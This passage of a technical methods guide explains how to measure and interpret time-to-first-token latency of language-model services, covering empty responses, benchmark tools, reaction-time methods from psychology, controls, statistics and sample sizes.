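| Record their total time | (80 × 5 + 20 × 9) / 100 | 5.8 s |
| Leave them out | (80 × 5) / 80 | 5.0 s |

If a second model answered all 100 questions after an average of 4.5 seconds, the first model would seem faster if its empty responses were recorded as zero, and slower with either of the other methods.

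Recording a latency of zero for an empty response is always wrong, because it means that the first token arrived the moment the client sent the request. Leaving out the empty responses gives the correct mean for the 80 answers but not for the 100 questions, because the 20 left out had the longest reasoning. This would especially distort a study of difficulty, since the hardest questions would be the most likely to be missing.

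Total time is only a lower bound on TTFT here. With a higher limit, the same 20 answers would have started after more than 9 seconds, so the mean for all 100 questions would be above 5.8 seconds. The tester could also report a median by ranking the 20 empty responses behind the other 80, provided none of the 80 took longer than 9 seconds. The median then lies between the 50th and 51st fastest responses, so the tester doesn't need to know how long the missing answers would have taken. Neither method works when an immediate end token or a filter caused the empty response, because more time wouldn't have produced an answer.

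### What benchmarks do with them

vLLM's benchmark for text completion can treat two empty responses differently. Because an empty chunk can stop its clock, a response that consists only of an end token may get a normal TTFT and count as successful. If no chunk with an output entry arrives, the benchmark marks the request as failed. Only successful requests enter the mean, and the benchmark reports the number of failures separately.

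The saved data can still mislead, because the benchmark sets each request's TTFT to zero at the start and leaves it there if no valid chunk arrives. Anyone who averages these records without removing the failed requests will treat missing tokens as if they had arrived instantly. If every request fails, the benchmark prints a warning and reports a mean TTFT of zero.

AIPerf calculates a time to first token only if at least one chunk has content. If a server streams the reasoning in a separate field and the model reaches its limit before the answer, AIPerf records a time to first token but no time to first output token. The averages of the two measures can then cover different requests. If the user sets a maximum acceptable delay, AIPerf also reports the share of requests that met it, with failed requests included in the total. According to NVIDIA's documentation, including them prevents a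 server that drops requests under load from looking good because the remaining ones were fast.

Stormlog, a tool for measuring model performance, avoids the false zero by allowing the TTFT to be None and recording the time to the first chunk in a separate field. Each record also includes the finish reason and token usage.

Researchers can also explain missing values in the text. Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut repeatedly tried and failed to get a TTFT for one Gemma model on the Mac at the two longest prompt lengths. They excluded those records from the comparisons that needed complete timings and said so in a footnote. Averaging that model's remaining times across prompt lengths would have made it look faster than it was, because the slowest cases were missing.

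### What to report

A study should give the number of tokens the server received, including the template and any system prompt it counts, even if the user's text was empty. It should also give the output limit, the number of empty completions, and the finish reason and token usage for each. For the example above, this would be enough: "We sent 100 requests with a limit of 400 output tokens. Eighty returned text, with a mean TTFT of 5.0 seconds. The other 20 ended after 9.0 seconds without returning text, each with finish reason 'length' and 400 reasoning tokens."

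## What must a study do before its timings support a claim about internals?

A study that uses timings as evidence about a model has to show that the supposed cause changed the delay and that other causes would not have changed it in the same way. Psychologists have had the same problem since the 19th century because they infer mental processes from response times. Two of their methods suit some parts of a served model but don't work inside a forward pass.

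### Subtracting one delay from another

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders, in *The speed of mental processes* (1868), broke reaction times into parts by comparing tasks. Hanover College's *Reaction Time* lists the three he used:

- In an a-reaction, there is one stimulus and one response.
- In a b-reaction, there are several stimuli, each with its own response.
- In a c-reaction, there are several stimuli, but only one of them requires a response.

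A c-reaction requires people to identify the stimulus, and a b-reaction also requires them to select a response. Suppose the a-, c- and b-reactions took 200, 250 and 290 ms. Subtraction would then give 50 ms for identifying the stimulus and 40 ms for selecting the response.

This assumes that adding a step leaves the others unchanged, which *Mental chronometry*, an encyclopedia article, calls "pure insertion". Lecture slides from the University of Rochester explain why the assumption can fail. People are readier to move when only one response is possible, so the simple task is faster for more than one reason. The c-reaction also requires people to choose whether to respond, and it sometimes takes longer than the b-reaction, which would make the time for selecting a response negative.

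Comparing a model's delay with reasoning on and off is a subtraction of this kind. For the speech models that Wang and colleagues timed, the difference in delay between the version with written reasoning and the one that answered directly almost exactly matched the time recorded for the reasoning and its markers. But each request had the GPU to itself. On a commercial service, if changing the setting also caused a cache miss, the subtraction would count the extra prefill as reasoning time.

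### Changing two factors at once

A century after Donders, the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The researcher changes two factors, rather than removing a stage, and checks whether their combined effect on the mean time equals the sum of their separate effects. If each factor affects a different stage and the stages follow one another, the effect of one factor should be the same at every level of the other.

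The table applies this to the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. It includes only prefill and, for the distant client, the 70 ms round trip across the Atlantic.

| Condition | 2,500 tokens | 5,000 tokens | Effect of the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby client, nothing cached | 104 ms | 216 ms | 112 ms |
| Distant client, nothing cached | 174 ms | 286 ms | 112 ms |
| Nearby client, 95% cached | 5 ms | 12 ms | 7 ms |

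Distance to the server and prompt length have additive effects on time to first token, because distance changes the network delay and length changes the prefill time. Caching and prompt length interact, because both change how much prefill the server has to do.

Sternberg (2013) explains in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that additive effects support the idea of separate stages but don't prove it. He was answering Stafford and Gurney, who had discussed an experiment in which people named the colour of a printed word and ignored its meaning. Paler colours and words that named a different colour both slowed people down, and the two effects were additive. Stafford and Gurney claimed that a single process could produce this pattern, but Sternberg pointed out that their own simulation didn't produce it. In the simulation, conflicting words took between 1.00 and 1.77 units of time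 longer than neutral words, depending on how strong the colour was. If the effects had been additive, this difference would have been constant.

Sternberg accepts that other models also predict additive effects, including ones whose processes don't run strictly one after another. All the alternatives he knew of still contained distinct processes, so additivity is better evidence that two processes are distinct than that one finishes before the other starts.

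He also warns against confusing a process with the part that carries it out. Prefill and decode are separate stages, but the same layers usually do both. Finding two stages in a model's timings therefore doesn't show that its architecture has two corresponding components.

On a busy server, factors that seem to belong to different stages, such as prompt length and server load, can interact. Suppose a server handles up to 2,048 tokens per step. An 8,192-token prompt needs four steps if it runs alone, and eight if other users' tokens fill half of each step. A 2,048-token prompt needs one step alone and two under the same load. Load therefore adds four steps to the long prompt but only one to the short prompt, not counting any time in a queue.

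Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, distinguishes a pure measure, which reflects one process, from a composite measure, which reflects several. TTFT is a composite measure. An outsider who wants to divide TTFT into stages has to test which factors affect which stage and whether the stages' times sum to the total. An operator with separate timers for queueing and prefill has nearly pure measures, and can check directly whether a longer prompt changes one time but not the other.

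Neither method can divide a forward pass into steps such as recognizing a name and recalling a fact. Both work only if a step takes longer when it has more to do, but a forward pass takes about the same time for any two prompts of equal length.

### What a slow response is evidence for

A slow response supports an explanation only to the extent that it would be less likely if the explanation were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

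odds after the response = odds before × (chance of a slow response if the explanation is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a service uses hidden reasoning, and then waits more than five seconds for an answer. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the tester's conclusion depends on the server's load.

| Server | Chance of a slow response with hidden reasoning | Chance without it | Probability of hidden reasoning after a slow response |
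|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80% | 2% | 94% |
| Busy | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Overloaded | 100% | 100% | 30% |

On the overloaded server, the tester has learned nothing, because every response would be slow anyway.

Sending more of the same requests may not help much, because one long queue can delay them all. Ten independent slow responses on the busy server would raise the probability to 96%, but ten delayed by the same queue are little better evidence than one.

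A comparison gives stronger evidence. Suppose the tester sends ten pairs of requests, one with reasoning on and one with it off, in random order. If the setting had no effect, the chance that the request with reasoning on would be slower in all ten pairs is 1 in 1,024. If the model does reason, and this makes the request slower 95% of the time, the chance of that result is about 60%. If the tester initially put the probability that the model reasons at 30%, ten out of ten would raise it to 99.6%.

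That calculation leaves out other ways the setting could slow the response, such as a cache miss. The study has to be designed to exclude them.

### Choosing and ordering the requests

Before they collect any data, testers should decide what starts and stops the clock. Otherwise an empty chunk or a reasoning token may stop the clock early for one service but not another, which will look like a difference in speed. They should also decide in advance how to count empty responses, so that they can't choose the method that gives the clearest result.

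The prompts should have the same number of tokens, as counted by the server, or the effect of length may look like an effect of difficulty. How close the match has to be depends on the size of the effect. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 25 extra tokens add about 1 ms, which hardly matters for a 100 ms effect but is a tenth of a 10 ms effect. The prompts should also ask for the same kind of answer.

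Each prompt should start with a unique string, because a repeated opening can cause a cache hit. The string can be short, since Gu and colleagues put the chance that two of their random-letter prompts would share the first 15 tokens at less than 1 in 10²⁵. If a study needs a shared opening, as Epoch AI's did, the unique string should come directly after it, and the reported number of cached tokens should match the length of that opening.

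Unless the study is about reasoning, testers should turn reasoning off and check the token counts. Asking the model not to reason isn't enough, since hidden reasoning could still add seconds that the tester attributes to prefill. Epoch AI's prompt told the models not to think or analyze, but the researchers didn't rely on that instruction alone.

Testers should use a dated model version and run all the conditions over the same period, so that they don't mistake a change to the model or the servers for an effect of the conditions.

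Testers should also mix the conditions within short blocks of time. Suppose a service's time to first token rises steadily by 300 ms over an afternoon. If a tester sends all the easy questions first and then all the hard ones, the hard ones will take 150 ms longer on average even if difficulty has no effect. If the tester instead divides the afternoon into 100 blocks, each with one easy and one hard question in random order, the time rises by only 3 ms within a block, and the random order cancels most of that across the blocks.

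### Checking that the method works

Computer security researchers have studied how small a timing difference an outsider can detect, because such differences can reveal encryption keys. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009) found in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* that an attacker could measure events to within 15 to 100 microseconds across the internet and 100 nanoseconds on a local network.

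The researchers could check their accuracy because they knew how long the server had been told to pause. According to a 2007 draft of the paper, a client told the server how long to pause before replying, using 46 different pauses from 100 nanoseconds to 8 milliseconds. The researchers then used a statistical test to compare sets of response times. They counted how often the test wrongly found a difference in 200 trials with equal pauses, and how often it missed one in another 200 with unequal pauses. They considered a difference detectable only if both error rates were below 5%.

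A study can include a sham comparison, which sends identical requests under two labels, A and B, to guard against mistaking a fault in the procedure for an effect. For instance, if a script always sends A before B, A may have to open the connection while B reuses it, making A slower. If a tester runs 200 sham comparisons at the 5% significance level, about 10 should come out significant by chance, so 25 would suggest that something is wrong.

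A positive control checks whether the study can detect an effect of known size. Without one, a tester who finds no difference can't tell whether no difference existed or the measurements were too noisy to show it. For example, a program on the tester's own computer could delay a random half of the requests by 100 ms. If the analysis can't find this delay, it probably can't find an unknown delay of the same size either. To check the server as well, the tester can add several thousand uncached tokens to some prompts and see whether TTFT rises.

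Known delays can also reveal faults in the measuring computer. When Crosby and colleagues used a laptop with a Pentium 4 processor as the client, more than a third of the short delays (up to 80 microseconds) produced the same response time regardless of their length. By testing other computers, they traced the problem to the laptop's processor, possibly its power-saving features, after first suspecting a router or switch.

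### Connecting the difference with a cause

Changing the supposed cause in several steps gives stronger evidence than comparing two conditions. If prefix caching explains a faster response, caching a larger share of the prompt should save more time. For a 5,000-token prompt to the 8-billion-parameter model, prefill should take about 216 ms with nothing cached, 112 ms with half cached and 12 ms with 95% cached. A gap in the queue could make one condition faster by chance, but it is unlikely to produce all three values in the right order and proportion.

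Repeating the study on another day and from another region guards against mistaking the state of one data centre for a property of the model. The study should cover at least two days with different levels of load, such as a weekday afternoon and a weekend.

Finally, researchers can reproduce the pattern on an open-weight model with a timer on each stage. This shows whether the proposed mechanism produces an effect of roughly the right size and shape, so they don't rely on a plausible explanation that would change the delay by only a few milliseconds. A closed service might still use a different mechanism that produces the same pattern.

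### When a slow response delays the next request

Many test scripts wait for each response before sending the next request. If the server stalls, the script stops sending requests just when responses would be slowest, so the results contain too few slow responses, a problem engineers call coordinated omission.

Suppose a tester plans to send one request per second for 100 seconds. The server usually answers in 0.1 seconds, but it freezes for ten seconds in the middle of the test and then immediately clears the backlog. A script that waits for each response before sending the next request sends only one request during the freeze and skips the other nine.

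| Method | Requests | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each response | 91 | 0.21 s | 0.1 s |
| Send on schedule | 100 | 0.65 s | 5.1 s |

Sending requests on a schedule better reflects what users experience, since users don't wait for one another. But the tester's own requests may then overlap and compete for the same GPU, which is a problem in a study of the model.

Epoch AI sent its requests one at a time and aimed to start one every four seconds. The median gap between starts was 4.01 seconds for GPT-5.6 Terra but 9.00 for Claude Opus 5, because slow responses delayed the next request. Sending requests one at a time was reasonable for a study of how delay grows with prompt length, and every block still contained each length once. The timings would be less suitable for estimating how often Opus users wait a very long time.

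### Statistics for long tails

A study should publish every measured delay, or at least a plot of the distribution and several percentiles, because a small delay on every request can raise the mean as much as a large delay on a few. With 100 requests, the mean rises by 0.1 seconds whether every request takes 0.1 seconds longer or only one takes 10 seconds longer.

The best percentile to compare depends on the effect. In tests by Crosby and colleagues, response times had a long right tail, and low percentiles followed the server's true pause much more closely than the mean or median did. The minimum was noisier than percentiles slightly above it, although the researchers had expected it to be best because a network can only add delay. The best percentile was also hard to predict. It was the 12th when a cable connected two computers directly and the 0.9th when they were connected through a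 switch.

Low percentiles work well for detecting causes that slow every request, such as a longer prompt, but they can miss a cause that slows only some requests. If a service sends 20% of requests to a slower reasoning model, the fastest 10% of responses may not change. Very low percentiles also require a lot of data. With 141 requests, the 1st percentile is one of the two fastest responses.

Crosby and colleagues rejected the usual t-test, which compares means, because the means of their raw data were too unstable. A rank-sum test, which sorts all the times together and compares the ranks of the two groups, also performed poorly. Their most sensitive method, the "box test", takes the range between two low percentiles of each group, such as the 2nd and 5th. It reports a difference if the two ranges don't overlap and the group expected to be faster has the lower one. The researchers tried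 12,000 pairs of percentiles and used their knowledge of the true pauses to keep the best pair for each computer. A tester who doesn't know the true pauses would have to choose the percentiles from separate pilot data, and would probably get less accurate results.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used in the Stanford audit doesn't assume a bell-shaped distribution, but its standard p-value assumes that the requests are independent. A permutation test can account for load shared by requests in the same block. A program randomly swaps the condition labels within each block thousands of times and counts how often the swapped data give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

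Confidence intervals must also account for requests that aren't independent. Requests sent within the same minute often share a queue, so 100 requests may contain much less information than 100 independent ones. A whole-block bootstrap repeatedly draws a set of blocks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the effect from each set. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works best with many blocks. Epoch AI had only five for GPT-5.6 Sol, which allow only 126 different combinations, so that model's interval is rough even with 5,000 repetitions.

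Studies that make many comparisons also need a stricter significance threshold. If a tester compares 20 pairs of identical conditions at the 5% level, and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% here, brings this chance below 5%. The same problem arises when a study tries several percentiles or rules for excluding slow responses and reports only the best result, even if the paper mentions just one test.

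### How many requests are enough?

For a comparison of two means, the number of requests needed per condition is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 300 ms, detecting a 100 ms difference takes about 141 requests per condition. Detecting a 10 ms difference takes about 14,100, because an effect one tenth the size needs 100 times as many requests. At one request every four seconds, the first study would take about 19 minutes and the second about 31 hours.

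Real services can be noisier. In Epoch AI's main fits, the noise corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.1 seconds for Claude Opus 5. At those levels, detecting a 100 ms difference would take about 290 requests per condition for Sonnet and 6,900 for Opus. The prompts in those fits had at least 50,000 tokens, so tests with short prompts might need fewer requests.

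If the timings have a long tail, a small pilot study can miss it, and the formula will then underestimate how many requests are needed. Suppose the standard deviation is 300 ms, except that 2% of requests wait an extra 10 seconds. The overall standard deviation is then 1.43 seconds, and detecting a 100 ms difference in means takes about 3,200 requests per condition. But a pilot of 30 requests has a 55% chance of containing none of the long waits, in which case the tester would plan for only about 141 requests per condition. Comparing medians or lower percentiles would reduce this problem.

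The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose a tester sends them in bursts of ten, with each burst testing only one condition, and delays within a burst have a correlation of 0.3. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, from 141 to about 520. Putting both conditions in every burst avoids most of this increase, because the shared delay affects both.

Extra requests don't correct for drift. If the service became 100 ms slower between one condition and the next, 14,100 requests would give a more precise estimate of a difference that still included the slowdown.

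The microsecond accuracy in Crosby's study doesn't carry over to language models, because the study's server only paused and replied, and its analysis assumed that random delays had the same distribution for every request. Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues note in *Timeless Timing Attacks* that the number of measurements an attacker needs depends largely on how much the delays vary, and that much of the variation comes from the network. With a busy language model, queueing and batching can add far more variation than the network does, and they may affect long prompts differently from short ones.

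### What each kind of claim needs

The table gives the least evidence that would support each kind of claim. All of them also need the precautions above.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Service speed: "Users wait less for A than for B" | Requests sent on schedule at different times of day and from the users' regions, with the same stop rule, several percentiles and a count of failures |
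| Cache use: "The server reused earlier work" | Attempted hits and misses of equal length in random order, with reported cached-token counts where available. For one particular request, a reported count, since timing alone is seldom enough |
| Hidden reasoning: "The model reasoned before answering" | The same prompts at several reasoning settings, timed to the first answer token, with reported reasoning-token counts. If the setting is fixed, the counts and a comparison with visible decoding speed |
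| Architecture: "The model uses full attention" | Delays at many prompt lengths with reasoning off and caching controlled, plus evidence against server explanations, such as more chips for longer prompts |
| Content of processing: "The model considered two answers" | Measurements of the model's activations, and an intervention on them that changes the output as the claim predicts |

### Why claims about content need access to the model

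Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers. For a ten-token prompt, a model with 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096 produces about 1.3 million of them, counting only one vector per token and layer, while the time to first token is a single number. Two prompts can have the same delay and differ in every activation, so no number of timings can show which facts the model retrieved or which answers it considered.

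*Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Since a token can attend only to earlier ones, these models process an image placed before a question without any information about the question. Repeating both the image and the question improved the average score of all 12 models tested. For the nine open models, the total response time changed by at most 0.16 seconds when averaged by model family, but this timing difference does not show why the answers improved.

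The researchers placed an extra block of tokens after the image and question, followed by the cue "Answer:". When the model chose its answer, they let it attend only to the block and the cue, so any information about the question had to come through the block. The model was more accurate with the full prompt than with the cue alone. When the block was a second copy of the image, the model recovered between 81% and 103% of that gain.

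A block could help even if it initially contained nothing useful. With an image of random noise, the Qwen2.5-VL models gained 21 to 33 percentage points over the cue alone, while a plain white image produced almost no gain. The researchers matched the blocks' main token counts, so the two images would probably take about the same time to process, even though only the noise image's tokens stored information that helped with the answer.

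The researchers then stopped the block from attending to the original image and question during prefill. Accuracy fell to within 4.6 points of its level with the cue alone. This indicates that most of the useful information had passed from the prompt into the block, and that the block hadn't simply made the model favour certain answers.

Such an intervention is important because a classifier might predict the right answer from a layer's activations even if later layers don't use that information. Changing or blocking the activations tests whether they affect the output. Zhang and colleagues forced the model to answer through the block. Their experiment shows that the stored information was enough to improve the answer, but the model might rely on it less when it can also attend to the original image and question.

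### What to report

- The exact model version, service, region, dates and times of day
- When the clock started and stopped, and which software measured it
- The number of input, cached, reasoning and output tokens for each request
- The reasoning setting, output limit and other sampling settings
- The order of the requests, the size of the blocks, and whether each request waited for the one before
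- The number of failed, empty and excluded responses, with the reasons
- The results of the sham comparison and the positive control
- The distribution of delays in each condition, with several percentiles and confidence intervals based on whole blocks
- The number of comparisons made, and which of them the researchers planned in advance
- The other explanations considered, and the result that counts against each
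- The code and the individual timings
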